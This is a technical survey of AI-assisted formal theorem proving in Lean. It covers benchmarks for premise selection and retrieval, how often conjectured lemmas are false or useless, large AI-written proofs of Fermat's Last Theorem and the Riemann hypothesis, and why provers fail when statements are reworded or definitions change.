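ReProver's results show that bad premise suggestions can be worse than none. In the default setting, its premises lowered the proof rate from 16.9 to 12.0 per cent. The drop seems to come from Aesop, which tries to apply the premises directly and may spend time on irrelevant ones. The proof rate fell from 16.9 to 11.4 per cent when only Aesop used the premises, but rose from 9.4 to 12.9 per cent when only Zipperposition did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ReProver, which was trained to choose the next tactic, not to complete a proof.

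### Finding one lemma, and finding all of them

Gao and colleagues built two benchmarks for searching Mathlib in ordinary language. The first, MathlibQR, has 946 queries for 200 library entries. Each entry has up to six descriptions, such as a formula, a slogan or a nickname like "Hall's marriage theorem". Each query has only one right answer, so the benchmark tests how well a system searches, not how well it assembles premises for a proof.

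The fairest comparison uses the 810 queries whose answers were in every system's copy of Mathlib. LeanExplore, which combines several kinds of search, had a recall at 10 of 57 per cent. LeanFinder, whose encoder was specially trained on Mathlib queries, reached 70 per cent, and LeanSearch v2 reached 78 per cent without such training. Xu and colleagues later reported a recall at 10 of 79 per cent for Lean Graph Search, and a recall at 100 of 95 per cent.

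The hardest queries describe a special case of a general theorem. For example, a user might want a continuous function that separates the intervals [0, 1] and [2, 3], while Mathlib states the result for closed sets in any normal topological space. LeanFinder had the right entry in its top ten for 8 of these 23 queries, and LeanSearch v2 did for 18.

An outdated library also lowers recall considerably. On all 946 queries, LeanFinder's recall at 10 drops from 70 to 60 per cent, mainly because its copy of Mathlib lacks some of the answers, which better ranking cannot recover.

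The second benchmark, MathlibMPR, measures something closer to what a prover needs. It has 69 theorems from recent additions to Mathlib. Experts identified the key steps of each proof and grouped the lemmas that could be used for each step. Each theorem has one to eight groups, about three on average, and a selector gets credit for a group if it finds any lemma in it.

LeanSearch v2's planning mode found 46 per cent of the groups in its top ten suggestions, and every group for 21 of the 69 theorems (30 per cent). The next-best system, DIVER, is a general retrieval system for questions that take several steps of reasoning. It found 38 per cent of the groups, and every group for 17 theorems. If hits were independent, a selector with 46 per cent recall would find all the groups for a three-group theorem only about 10 per cent of the time. LeanSearch v2's rate across all 69 theorems is higher,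 partly because some theorems have a single group and probably also because a good plan tends to lead to several of the right lemmas at once.

Longer lists of suggestions help only to a limited extent. With 50 suggestions, LeanSearch v2 had a complete set of premises for 30 theorems. Xu and colleagues reran it with newer language models and also tested their own system, Lean Graph Search. With 50 suggestions, LeanSearch v2 covered 41 per cent of the theorems on average and Lean Graph Search 44 per cent, so each still lacked a complete set for more than half.

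On MathlibMPR, LeanPremise found 5 per cent of the groups in its top ten, and 10 per cent in its top 30. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 73 per cent in LeanHammer's tests, because LeanHammer's labels include every premise in a proof, even routine ones, whereas MathlibMPR keeps only the key steps. LeanPremise also received only the formal goal, searched its own older copy of the library, and had no language model to plan the proof. Gao and colleagues attribute the low scores to this mismatch rather than to the quality of the selectors.

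### A test from computer science

Formal verification of software uses different facts from those in a mathematics library. *CSLibPremiseBench* (Ji, 2026) tests premise selection on CSLib, a Lean library that covers algorithms, computability, programming languages and logics. The benchmark has 801 theorems and 1,875 possible premises.

None of the methods was a neural network. The baseline was BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. Its recall at 10 was 52.4 per cent and its MRR was 0.506. Adding a score for matching names raised these to 52.8 per cent and 0.520. A more elaborate method, which also used the library's file structure, had the highest MRR, 0.524, but slightly lower recall at 10. Its lead in MRR over BM25 with name matching was small enough to be due to chance.

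This task is much easier than LeanDojo's, although the scores look similar to the 50 per cent recall there. A theorem in CSLib has an average of 153 accessible premises, compared with about 33,000 in LeanDojo. When Ji raised the average number of candidates from 153 to 1,002 on the same 781 theorems, the MRR of BM25 fell from 0.51 to 0.47. A recall figure therefore means little without the size of the candidate pool.

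### Keeping the prover fixed

Gao and colleagues measured how much a prover depends on search by changing only the search tool. The prover was the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote a proof, read Lean's error messages and revised the proof up to eight times. They tested it on FATE-H, a set of 100 graduate-level algebra problems, and on 50 of the theorems in MathlibMPR. On FATE-H, the model solved 4 per cent of the problems without retrieval, 16 per cent with the general-purpose retriever INF-X-Retriever, and 20 per cent with LeanSearch v2's planning mode.

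Xu and colleagues later ran similar tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro, allowing it up to 32 revisions. They added 60 olympiad problems and tried LeanSearch v2 and Lean Graph Search, each with and without planning.

A third experiment retrieved whole worked examples. *ProofEvolve* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gave the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B one attempt at each of 744 competition-style theorems. In one condition, the prompt included the eight most relevant proofs from a library of 5,546 that the same model had written earlier.

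| Experiment | Problems | Solved without search | Solved with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 100 from FATE-H | 4 | 7 to 20 |
| Gao and colleagues | 50 from MathlibMPR | 2 | 3 to 7 |
| Xu and colleagues | 100 from FATE-H | 47 | 70 to 75 |
| Xu and colleagues | 50 from MathlibMPR | 23 | 39 to 41 |
| Xu and colleagues | 60 olympiad problems | 24 | 27 to 31 |
| Ye and colleagues | 744 competition-style | 49.5% | 53.4% |

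The ranges cover the different search tools. In the later tests, having any of these tools mattered much more than having the best one. On FATE-H, the weakest tool added 23 solved problems, and the strongest added five more than that.

LeanSearch v2's lead over INF-X-Retriever in the earlier test is weak evidence of better retrieval. A difference of four problems out of 100 could easily be chance. The planning mode also gives the prover a proof outline, which may help even if the retrieved lemmas don't. Without planning, LeanSearch v2 led to 14 solved problems, fewer than INF-X-Retriever. But that comparison is also flawed because INF-X-Retriever supplied premises from the first attempt and LeanSearch v2 only after a failure. The gap between 4 and 20 is too large to be chance, though the outline may explain part of it.

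Extra revisions didn't make up for the lack of search. With eight revisions and a search tool, Gemini solved between 49 and 56 of the FATE-H problems, compared with 47 with 32 revisions and no search. When Xu and colleagues gave the model a record of its failed attempts, it solved 52 problems without search and between 71 and 81 with it.

The evidence is mixed on whether search matters less as provers improve. Both teams tested LeanSearch v2 without planning on FATE-H, and both have results for eight revisions. With search, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 14 problems instead of 4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 49 instead of 35. Search more than tripled the weaker prover's score and raised the stronger one's by 40 per cent, but the stronger one gained more problems. The comparison is rough because the two set-ups differ in their prompts and in how many results the model sees.

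In Xu and colleagues' tests, search produced the smallest gains on olympiad problems, perhaps because they depend more on a clever argument than on an obscure lemma. It also made those runs 1.4 to 2.6 times as expensive. On the MathlibMPR theorems, search without planning reduced the total cost by about a fifth, presumably because the model needed fewer revisions.

Ye and colleagues included a control that the other two teams lacked. They put eight random proofs from the library into the prompt to test whether examples would help regardless of relevance. The model solved 49.6 per cent of the theorems, almost the same as with no examples, so the gain came from relevance. The gain was modest. Because the examples contained complete proofs, the experiment doesn't show what effect a list of premises alone would have had.

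### One recorded proof among many

Recall compares a selector's suggestions with the premises of one particular proof. If the theorem has another proof, a selector that finds all of that proof's premises may still score zero.

MathlibMPR partly corrects for this. For some of its theorems, the experts also listed the premises of alternative proofs, and full-set recovery counts any listed proof. This adds only about one to three percentage points to the stronger systems' scores and doesn't change which system comes first.

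But the experts could list only the alternatives they thought of. The language model that judges LeanSearch v2's outlines approved one for 46 of the 69 theorems, while the top 50 suggestions contained a complete set from the experts' lists for only 30. So in at least 16 cases, the judge approved an outline even though the suggestions contained no such set. In each of these cases, either the judge was wrong or the outline used a valid proof that nobody had listed, and only trying to complete the proof would show which.

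Even for the recorded proof, it's not obvious which premises count. CSLibPremiseBench labels each proof with the CSLib lemmas and definitions named in its text, so it misses any that `simp` or another tactic uses without naming them. The benchmark also excluded 414 theorems because its labeling program could not identify any CSLib premises named in their proofs.

Ji checked a sample of 300 theorems against the proof objects that Lean builds from the text. Only 462 of the sample's 958 labelled premises (48 per cent) appeared in those objects. The others may still have been useful, because a tactic can use a definition to simplify a goal without leaving a trace in the finished proof, and because the program Ji used couldn't process every theorem. LeanPremise's training data avoids part of this problem by combining premises from the finished proof object with the facts named in `simp` and rewriting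 steps.

A low recall score doesn't prove that a selector is bad. The proof rate is the safer measure because it doesn't depend on labels, though it depends on the prover as well as the selector.

### When the answers leak

A test theorem can leak in at least two ways. The training data may include the theorem or a close variant, as with the quaternion lemmas. The search tool may also retrieve the same theorem under another name, together with its proof.

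Ye and colleagues checked their data for the second kind of leak. The data consisted of 20,554 theorems from Lean Workbook, a large collection of competition-style problems. They used automatic tests to find 6,935 theorems that were identical to another except for variable names, and 2,651 near duplicates. Removing these left 10,968 theorems, a reduction of 46.6 per cent.

They then set aside 1,000 theorems for testing and used the rest to build the library. Five language models compared each test theorem with its 64 closest neighbours in the library, looking for restatements of the same problem and for proofs that the prover could copy. Theorems flagged by at least two models were dropped. This removed another 256 theorems, more than a quarter of a test set that had already been through the automatic tests.

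A threshold of three flags would have removed 199 theorems instead of 256. All five judges were Claude models, so they may make the same mistakes, though they all agreed on 730 of the 1,000 theorems.

After the audit, relevant examples still helped, mostly without verbatim copying. Across three runs, there were 351 cases in which the model proved a theorem with relevant examples but failed without them in the matching run. The same theorem could count once in each run. In 322 of these cases, the accepted proof was not a verbatim copy of any example in the prompt. Some of these proofs may be lightly edited examples, so 322 is an upper limit on how often the model wrote something new.

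The audit didn't cover Qwen3.5's original training data. Lean Workbook is public, and so are the machine-written proofs that Ye and colleagues started from. If the model had memorised some of these proofs, its scores with and without retrieval would probably both be too high, but the difference between them would be affected less.

MathlibMPR guards against training leaks by using theorems added to Mathlib more than six months after Claude Sonnet 4.5's training cutoff, and after the search tools had copied the library. A newer model may have seen the theorems and their proofs, so anyone who reuses the benchmark has to check the dates again.

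### From mathematics libraries to AI systems

None of these benchmarks comes from the verification of an AI system. Most use Mathlib or mathematics problems, and CSLib covers general computer science. Ji mentions two related benchmarks for Lean, VeriSoftBench for software verification and FormalML for the theory of machine learning. Proving a theorem about learning algorithms in general, as in FormalML, is a different task from proving that a particular trained system meets its specification.

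The difference matters for premise selection because a verification project defines its own objects. The proof about `combine`, for example, needed the definition of `combine`, which is not in any library. Training a selector on Mathlib therefore gives it no examples of such definitions or of proofs that use them.

The closest evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who tested LeanPremise on six Lean projects outside Mathlib without retraining it. In the default setting, LeanHammer proved an average of 14.9 per cent of the theorems with no premises, 20.7 per cent with premises chosen by LeanPremise and 26.1 per cent with the premises from the human proofs. LeanPremise thus achieved 52 per cent of the gain from using the human proofs' premises, close to its 55 per cent on Mathlib in the same setting.

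The results behind this average vary widely between projects, though. In the Seymour project, LeanPremise raised LeanHammer's proof rate from 6 to 24 per cent. In Foundation, the rate was 38 per cent either way. In Carleson, LeanHammer proved nothing with or without LeanPremise, and only 7 per cent with the premises from the human proofs. A team verifying an AI system can't tell from these results which project its own would resemble, so it would have to test the selector on its own lemmas.

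## How often are newly guessed lemmas false or useless?

False guesses are common. In *Goedel-Architect*, Chung, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a system that plans proofs by guessing lemmas. On 292 of 672 undergraduate competition problems (43 per cent), it guessed at least one lemma that it later proved false. It still solved three-quarters of the problems, because it could repair a plan after disproving part of it. Useless lemmas are harder to count, since a lemma can be true and still not help the proof.

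### A proof that rests on guesses

One problem in miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems, is to show that x⁵ never equals y² + 4 when x and y are integers. A plan for the proof might consist of two lemmas:

1. Dividing x⁵ by 11 leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 10.
2. Dividing y² + 4 by 11 leaves a remainder of 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 or 9.

The two lists have no number in common, so the theorem is true if both lemmas are. The result remains conditional until someone proves them both. In Lean, the word `sorry` can stand in for a missing proof, and Lean processes the rest of the file with a warning.

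In *ProofCompass* (Wischermann, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025), a general-purpose language model selects up to five lemmas, and a smaller model trained on Lean writes the proofs. The smaller model first proves the theorem with the lemmas as extra assumptions, then tries to prove each lemma. Lean checks the assembled proof.

Proving the theorem first shows that the lemmas are sufficient, but not that they are true. If the first lemma left out the 10, the two lists would still have nothing in common, so the theorem would still follow. But the lemma would be false, because 2⁵ is 32, which leaves a remainder of 10.

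A lemma can also be true but useless. For example, dividing y² + 4 by 7 instead of 11 always leaves a remainder of 1, 4, 5 or 6. But fifth powers can leave any remainder from 0 to 6, so comparing the remainders proves nothing.

A false or useless lemma cannot make a false theorem pass, as long as the kernel checks the finished proof. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that relies on this, where AI agents work together on large proofs. People check the main theorem, the definitions it depends on and a few milestone lemmas. Agents can add any other lemmas, including false ones, and can submit either a proof or a disproof of a lemma.

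### How Goedel-Architect works

Goedel-Architect uses the open-weight language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash at every stage:

1. The model writes a blueprint, a Lean file of definitions and unproved lemmas that lead to the theorem. Each lemma lists the others that its proof may use. Automatic checks reject circular plans and lemmas that don't contribute to the theorem.
2. A prover works on all the lemmas in parallel. For each one, it sees only that lemma and the definitions and lemmas on its list, and it can run Lean and search Mathlib.
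3. If the prover finds a counterexample, it can prove the negation of the lemma instead. Lean checks this proof like any other.
4. If the prover manages neither, it writes a report that classifies the lemma as false or as too hard, with a suggested fix.
5. The model revises the blueprint. It keeps the proved lemmas, corrects or drops the false ones and splits the hard ones into smaller lemmas. Then the prover tries again.

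The test problems came from PutnamBench, a collection of Lean versions of problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. The first blueprint was enough to solve 200 of the 672 problems (30 per cent). After up to 16 revisions, the total was 508 (76 per cent), and the whole run cost $294.

One of the problems is to show that if nᶜ is an integer for every positive integer n, then c is a non-negative integer. The blueprint included a lemma that every non-decreasing, integer-valued function f on the natural numbers satisfying f(ab) = f(a)f(b) is a power function, f(n) = nᵏ. The prover disproved this with the function that is always 0, which meets the conditions but isn't a power function, since 1ᵏ is 1. The revised lemma added the condition f(1) = 1.

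Another blueprint included a false lemma that doubling a number adds a zero to the end of its list of binary digits. Mathlib lists binary digits in the reverse of the usual written order, so 5 is [1, 0, 1], 10 is [0, 1, 0, 1], and the zero goes at the front. The revision corrected this lemma and a similar one about multiplying by four, and dropped several others that depended on the wrong order.

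### Why the true number is higher

The count of 292 includes only problems where the prover formally disproved a lemma, and each had between one and four such lemmas. Lemmas that the prover classified as false but couldn't disprove don't count, nor do false lemmas that it mistook for true but difficult ones. Chung and colleagues note that the prover ran out of budget more often than it found a disproof, so the number of uncounted false lemmas could be large.

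The 200 problems solved with the first blueprint can't have had a false lemma, because the prover proved every lemma in those blueprints. The 292 problems with false lemmas are therefore among the other 472, so 62 per cent of the problems that needed at least one revision had a false lemma. The system still solved at least 128 of the 292, because only 164 problems remained unsolved at the end.

These figures are per problem, so they don't give the share of lemmas that were false. Harder problems also go through more revisions, and each revision is another chance to guess wrong.

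### Twenty lemmas

Even a low error rate per lemma can leave most plans with at least one false lemma. Suppose a plan has twenty lemmas, each true with probability 0.95, and the errors are independent. The probability that all twenty are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so almost two plans in three contain a false lemma.

As with missed premises, errors in practice aren't independent. In the binary example, one misunderstanding produced several false lemmas. When errors cluster this way, more plans are free of errors than if the same number of errors occurred independently.

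Finding a false lemma early saves the time the prover would spend on it and on other lemmas that the next plan will drop. Suppose a plan has twenty lemmas, one of them false, and correcting that one makes ten of the others unnecessary. A true lemma takes ten minutes to prove, and a false one uses up its full limit of an hour. If the prover attempts all twenty before the plan is corrected, it wastes 60 minutes on the false lemma and 100 on the unnecessary ones, 160 in total.

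A quick test that takes one minute per lemma and detects 80 per cent of false ones would cut the average loss to 52 minutes, about a third of the loss without the test. The loss is the 20 minutes of testing if the test finds the false lemma before the proving starts, and 180 minutes if it doesn't.

Testing also makes it more likely that the whole plan is sound. If true lemmas always pass, a lemma that has passed is true with probability 0.95/0.96, or about 0.99. The chance that twenty such lemmas are all true is 81 per cent, compared with 36 per cent without testing.

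### Ways to catch a false lemma

The simplest test is to try the lemma on many inputs. Lean's Plausible tool does this, and Isabelle's Nitpick searches for counterexamples with a logical solver. The faulty lemma about fifth powers fails for five of the eleven possible remainders of x, so testing ten random integers would miss the error only 0.2 per cent of the time.

Random testing works less well when counterexamples are rare. The claim that no even number is prime has only one counterexample, 2, and a random number below a million is very unlikely to be 2. Other claims are hard to test by computation. The absolute value function disproves the claim that every continuous function is differentiable, but a program can't confirm that a function is continuous by trying a few inputs.

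A language model can look for counterexamples to a statement by reasoning about it, and then prove in Lean that they work. *h1* (2026) tells its prover that the target statement may be false and suggests testing it on small cases. The prover may switch to a disproof only if it has a concrete counterexample or a rigorous proof of the negation.

In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two models specifically for this task, one to propose counterexamples and one to write the proofs. Training data was scarce, so they made more by removing hypotheses from proved theorems. For example, removing "greater than 2" from "no even number greater than 2 is prime" gives the false claim above. This method turned about 322,000 theorems into 575,000 practice problems, although some have no counterexample because the theorem is true without the removed hypothesis.

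A counterexample to the shortened statement must violate the missing hypothesis, because otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. The training therefore also gave the models a smaller reward for proving that something violates the hypothesis, even if they couldn't prove the rest. This raised the first-attempt success rate on held-out practice problems from 43 to 49 per cent.

Li and colleagues then compared their models with nine others on three sets of problems. The table shows how many statements each model disproved in one attempt and within nine attempts.

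| Test set | Statements | Best other model (1 / 9 attempts) | Trained models (1 / 9 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems from counterexample textbooks | 1,058 | 127 / 224 | 222 / 302 |
| Steps from machine-written proofs | about 3,000 | 144 / 234 | 213 / 295 |
| Faulty translations of theorems into Lean | about 3,000 | 111 / 249 | 174 / 313 |

The proof steps are the closest to lemma conjecturing. The trained models disproved about 10 per cent of them within nine attempts. The rest may be true, or false in ways the models couldn't show, so this too is only a minimum for the share that are false. The trained models are small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the models they outperformed date from 2025, so current general-purpose models may do considerably better.

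Having a language model judge whether a statement looks provable takes less computation than having it write a proof. *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover for Rocq that uses this kind of check. After certain risky steps, such as introducing a new lemma or starting an induction, the model checks whether any of the resulting goals might have a counterexample. For inductions, it also checks whether the approach makes sense. If the model finds a problem, the prover goes back and tries something else.

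The check raised the number of theorems proved from 118 to 130 out of 200 with a simple keyword search for premises, and from 128 to 138 with a better search. The theorems come from real Rocq projects, including a verified compiler, so they are closer to verifying AI systems than Putnam problems are. But the check used 52 per cent more text per theorem with the simple search and 14 per cent more with the better one, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the search for counterexamples from the effect of the advice on induction.

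Such a judgement can be wrong, unlike a formal disproof, so the prover may abandon a true lemma it needs. Xu and colleagues use a similar check earlier, when the plan is still in ordinary language. A model judges whether each step is mathematically sound and how hard it would be to prove in Lean.

### True but useless

A lemma can be useless because it only restates the problem. *LEAP* (2026) describes an agent that expanded the definitions in its goal to get one lemma, then reversed the expansion to get a second lemma identical to the original goal. Lean accepted the plan because a statement follows from itself. LEAP normally has a language model review each plan and reject those that don't simplify the problem. Without this reviewer, the agent failed in all eight attempts. This example doesn't show how often agents make circular plans.

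A lemma can also be too big to prove in one step. The blueprint for one Putnam problem needed the fact that a polynomial of degree five with leading coefficient 1 and five different integer roots has at least three nonzero coefficients. The prover ran out of budget before proving this, but its report listed the cases to consider. If x⁵ is the only term, the only root is 0. If there is one other term, the polynomial either has 0 as a repeated root or has at most three integer roots. The next blueprint had a separate lemma for each case, and the prover proved them all.

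*Prover Agent* (2025) analyses mathematically when splitting a proof into lemmas helps. If a proof has four independent steps and a model gets each one right with probability 1/10, it needs 10,000 attempts on average to write the whole proof at once, but only 40 if each step is a separate lemma. Two lemmas of two steps each would take 200 attempts, whereas one of three steps and one of a single step would take 1,010, so it's best if the lemmas are about equally hard. Splitting an easy problem wastes effort. If the model gets each step right with probability 0.9, using four lemmas raises the average number of attempts from 1.5 to 4.4.

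The measured gains are much smaller than this suggests. Wischermann and colleagues tested their system on 244 miniF2F problems, with 128 attempts at each. The small model solved 51.6 per cent by itself and 53.3 per cent with selected lemmas, a difference of about four problems. When the larger model also supplied proofs in ordinary language, it solved 55.3 per cent. Without help, the small model needed 3,200 attempts per problem to get close to that rate.

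The wording of a lemma can also matter. For the theorem about x⁵ and y² + 4, Wischermann and colleagues compared lemmas that listed the possible remainders as separate equations, as the small model tended to do, with lemmas that expressed the remainder as a member of a set. The proof took an average of 12 attempts with the equations and 17.25 with the sets. The comparison covered one theorem with four runs per version, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

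### Fermat and Riemann

The largest published Lean proofs give some idea of how much unnecessary material AI-written proofs contain. Anthropic reports that its AI model Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive integers when n is greater than 2. The final proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 of the 30,300 theorems Claude proved along the way, or 97 per cent.

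The 97 per cent figure doesn't show how many of Claude's guesses were good, because it leaves out every lemma that Claude abandoned or never managed to prove. Claude also followed a published proof, which supplied the main steps. A lemma counts as used if the final proof depends on it, even if a shorter proof could do without it.

Claude's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, which kept a graph of all the theorem statements to help them choose what to prove next. Material from the failed attempts still makes up about 7 per cent of the final proof, leaving aside boilerplate. The project used about six billion tokens of output, or roughly 200,000 for each theorem proved. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

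Volunteers cut the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis by about a fifth within days, according to Dehaye (2026) in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the original version, lists 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Every file except the main one is imported by another, so no file was an obvious candidate for deletion, although importing a file doesn't mean using everything in it.

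On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a complete rewrite. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it has about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a readable one. The compact edition is about 230 times shorter than the original but proves the same theorems, and Lean's kernel accepted both.

Better lemmas explain only part of this reduction, and the line counts don't show how large a part. The readable edition is four times as long as the compact one, so presentation alone makes a big difference. The compact edition also has only 794 files, so it repeats much less material at the top of each file. Shorter proofs of the same lemmas could also account for some of the reduction.

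After the rewrite, volunteers made more than 2,000 changes to the readable edition in about two days, but the number of definitions and lemmas that the final theorem depends on fell by only 1.5 per cent. Dehaye, a mathematician who has worked on the Riemann zeta function, thinks that small edits have reached their limit and that a bigger idea is needed. He proposed one, an identity from combinatorics, but it doesn't shorten the proof by itself.

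## Why do learned provers fail on theorems within their reach?

A learned prover can prove a theorem almost every time in one wording and almost never in an equivalent one. Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, found theorems that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 never proved in 64 attempts but proved in all 16 attempts after rewording. Awkward definitions, changes to the library and unfamiliar subject matter also lead provers to fail on theorems they could otherwise prove.

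### The same theorem in different words

Let s(T) be the probability that Lean accepts a proof the prover writes for the statement T. A prover has success invariance if it is equally likely to prove equivalent statements:

```
s(T) = s(T′)   whenever T and T′ are equivalent
```

Two statements count as equivalent here if Lean tactics can turn each into the other. In one pair from Olejniczak and colleagues, S is the set of positive integers x for which x² + 4x + 4 < 20, and the task is to prove that the size of S is 2. The rewritten version has (x + 2)² < 20 instead, and its goal is "2 equals the size of S". A mathematician would call this the same problem, but a language model receives a different text. A proof of one version may also fail on the other, because Lean doesn't automatically treat even n + 1 and 1 + n as interchangeable.

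To measure the effect, the team had GPT-5.4 write 5 to 15 new versions of each of the 488 problems in miniF2F. They discarded versions that made a problem artificially complicated (for example, by writing 0! for 1) or too easy. For the rest, they produced Lean proofs that each new version is equivalent to the original. The benchmark, miniF2F-rw, has 5,726 rewritten statements. The table shows the percentage of problems each prover solved within eight attempts, first with the original wording and then with one randomly chosen rewriting.

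| Prover | Validation half | Test half |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 57.7 → 51.6 | 51.7 → 47.4 |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 58.6 → 53.9 | 52.9 → 49.5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, no reasoning | 78.4 → 71.1 | 61.7 → 59.7 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with reasoning | 78.1 → 75.9 | 71.0 → 68.5 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 81.1 → 79.5 | 74.6 → 72.9 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 73.4 → 70.9 | 68.2 → 66.5 |

The averages understate the variation, because rewritings that make some problems easier offset those that make others harder. But every prover did better on average with the originals than with the rewritings, which suggests that the effect of wording isn't pure luck. This is probably because miniF2F has been public for years and the provers are adapted to its style. The largest drop was on the validation half, which developers use to choose between versions of a model. Some rewritings may also be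 clumsier than the originals.

When DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reasoned in ordinary language before writing a proof, the drop on the validation half shrank from 7.3 points to 2.2, but on the test half it grew slightly, from 2.0 to 2.5. With reasoning, more attempts also reduced the validation drop, from 4.7 points with one attempt per problem to 1.4 with 32.

Provers that choose one tactic at a time, such as ReProver, avoid part of the problem because they work from Lean's current goal. Two texts that Lean translates into the same goal give them the same input, but a goal containing x² + 4x + 4 would still differ from one containing (x + 2)².

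### Splitting the attempts among several wordings

Olejniczak and colleagues propose a remedy called a rewriting ensemble, which needs no retraining. The prover makes N/K attempts at each of K rewritings of a theorem statement, instead of N attempts at one wording. If it proves any of them, the rewriting steps convert that proof into a proof of the original statement, and Lean checks the resulting proof.

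Suppose a prover has a 50 per cent chance per attempt on half of a theorem's wordings and no chance on the others. With eight attempts at one randomly chosen wording, its chance of proving the theorem is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5⁸), or about 50 per cent. With one attempt at each of eight randomly chosen wordings, the chance is 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90 per cent. Eight attempts at a wording that works would succeed 99.6 per cent of the time, but usually nobody knows in advance which wordings work.

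In the limit, the method makes any prover success invariant. Take two equivalent statements, and let both the number of rewritings and the number of attempts at each grow without bound. Assume that any rewriting the method can find from one statement will eventually turn up from the other as well. There are then two cases:

1. The prover has some chance of proving at least one of these rewritings. The method eventually includes that rewriting from either starting point, and enough attempts at it will produce a proof. Both success probabilities tend to 1.
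2. The prover has no chance with any of them, so both probabilities are 0.

The two statements end up with the same probability in both cases. This guarantee has little practical value by itself, since a prover with any chance of proving the original wording would eventually succeed without rewriting. The practical value of rewriting depends on how much it improves the success rate within a limited number of attempts.

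In the practical version, the ensemble consists of the original statement and seven rewritings. A program generates candidates mainly by applying Mathlib lemmas that state an unconditional equality or equivalence, then keeps the seven whose text the prover assigns the highest probability. With 64 attempts per problem, this raised DeepSeek-Prover-V2's success rate from 37.3 to 45.5 per cent on a set of inequalities that other researchers had transformed to test robustness. On the untransformed inequalities, the rate fell from 66.7 to 64.7 per cent. On miniF2F, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 gained 2.0 points on the validation half and 0.8 on the test half, while Goedel-Prover-SFT lost 1.2 and 0.2. The ensemble helps most when the wording is unfamiliar, and it can slightly lower the success rate when the prover already does well with the original wording.

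### Problems rewritten by experts

Most rewritings in miniF2F-rw change a formula only slightly. For *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of university-level problems, experts rewrote 30 problems by hand to look substantially different. One original problem is to prove that the weighted averages of the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1) fill the triangle given by x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x/2 + y ≤ 1. The new version is to prove that this triangle is the smallest convex set containing the three points.

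Of the 14 provers tested, 11 solved fewer problems after the rewriting, and the other three solved the same number. Goedel-Prover-V2 failed on the new versions of six problems it had solved, and solved none that it had previously failed. GPT-5.4 lost two and gained one.

These counts are small, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. The most common result was four problems lost and two gained, which could easily be chance. The 11 provers aren't independent evidence, since several are versions of the same model and all were tested on the same 30 problems. Some of the new versions may also be harder to prove than the originals. The triangle version, for example, needs an extra argument to connect weighted averages with the smallest convex set.

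### Awkward definitions

In Lean, the choice of definition can determine how much work a proof takes. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives the example of a "perfect set", a concept from topology. An early benchmark spelled out the definition because Mathlib didn't have one yet. A later version uses Mathlib's definition, which comes with many ready-made lemmas. On paper the two definitions are interchangeable, but in Lean someone has to prove that they are equivalent before using lemmas about one for the other.

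*TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how unfamiliar definitions affect provers. It took 150 exercises from a Lean version of Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*, which builds many basic concepts from scratch, and restated each one with Mathlib's definitions. The provers received all the definitions needed to state each exercise. With 128 attempts per exercise, specialised provers had a success rate about 26 percentage points lower with Tao's definitions than with Mathlib's. General-purpose models, which had eight attempts, also did worse with Tao's definitions. GPT-5.1 solved 78 exercises with Tao's definitions and 97 with Mathlib's, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 69 and 91.

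The drop grows with the number of the book's own definitions an exercise needs. When an exercise needed none, the specialised provers solved 67 per cent in Tao's version and 68 per cent in Mathlib's. When it needed ten or more, the provers solved 6 per cent in Tao's version and 53 per cent in Mathlib's.

In one exercise on backwards induction, the prover must show that a property holds for every number up to n if it holds for n and always passes from m + 1 down to m. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved this in 64 of 128 attempts with Mathlib's natural numbers and in none with Tao's. Tao defines m ≤ n to mean that n = m + a for some a, so the prover must first prove basic facts about order and addition that Mathlib already contains. The drop reflects this extra work as well as unfamiliarity. A team that verifies software with its own data types would face both problems.

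Users can also accidentally make a theorem harder to prove than necessary. A user of Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, reported doing this by writing a theorem in a form that lets several theorems refer to one another. Aristotle did not reorganise the statements and spent more than 24 hours on a nearly hopeless proof. This is a single anecdote, but choosing the wrong list for the induction in the proof about `combine` is a similar mistake.

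### Changes to the library

A prover learns the library's names and notation as they were at training time. *Growing Mathlib* (2025) explains that when maintainers rename a lemma, the old name still works for several months but triggers a warning. *Lean Pool* (2026), which describes an archive of formal mathematics maintained by AI agents, reports that 100 of 143 projects failed to compile after one Lean upgrade and 19 of 145 after a smaller one.

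Provers can lose some of their ability when Mathlib is updated. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) reports that Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 90 per cent of miniF2F with an older version of Mathlib and 80 per cent with a newer one. On PutnamBench, the number of problems it solved fell from 86 to 75.

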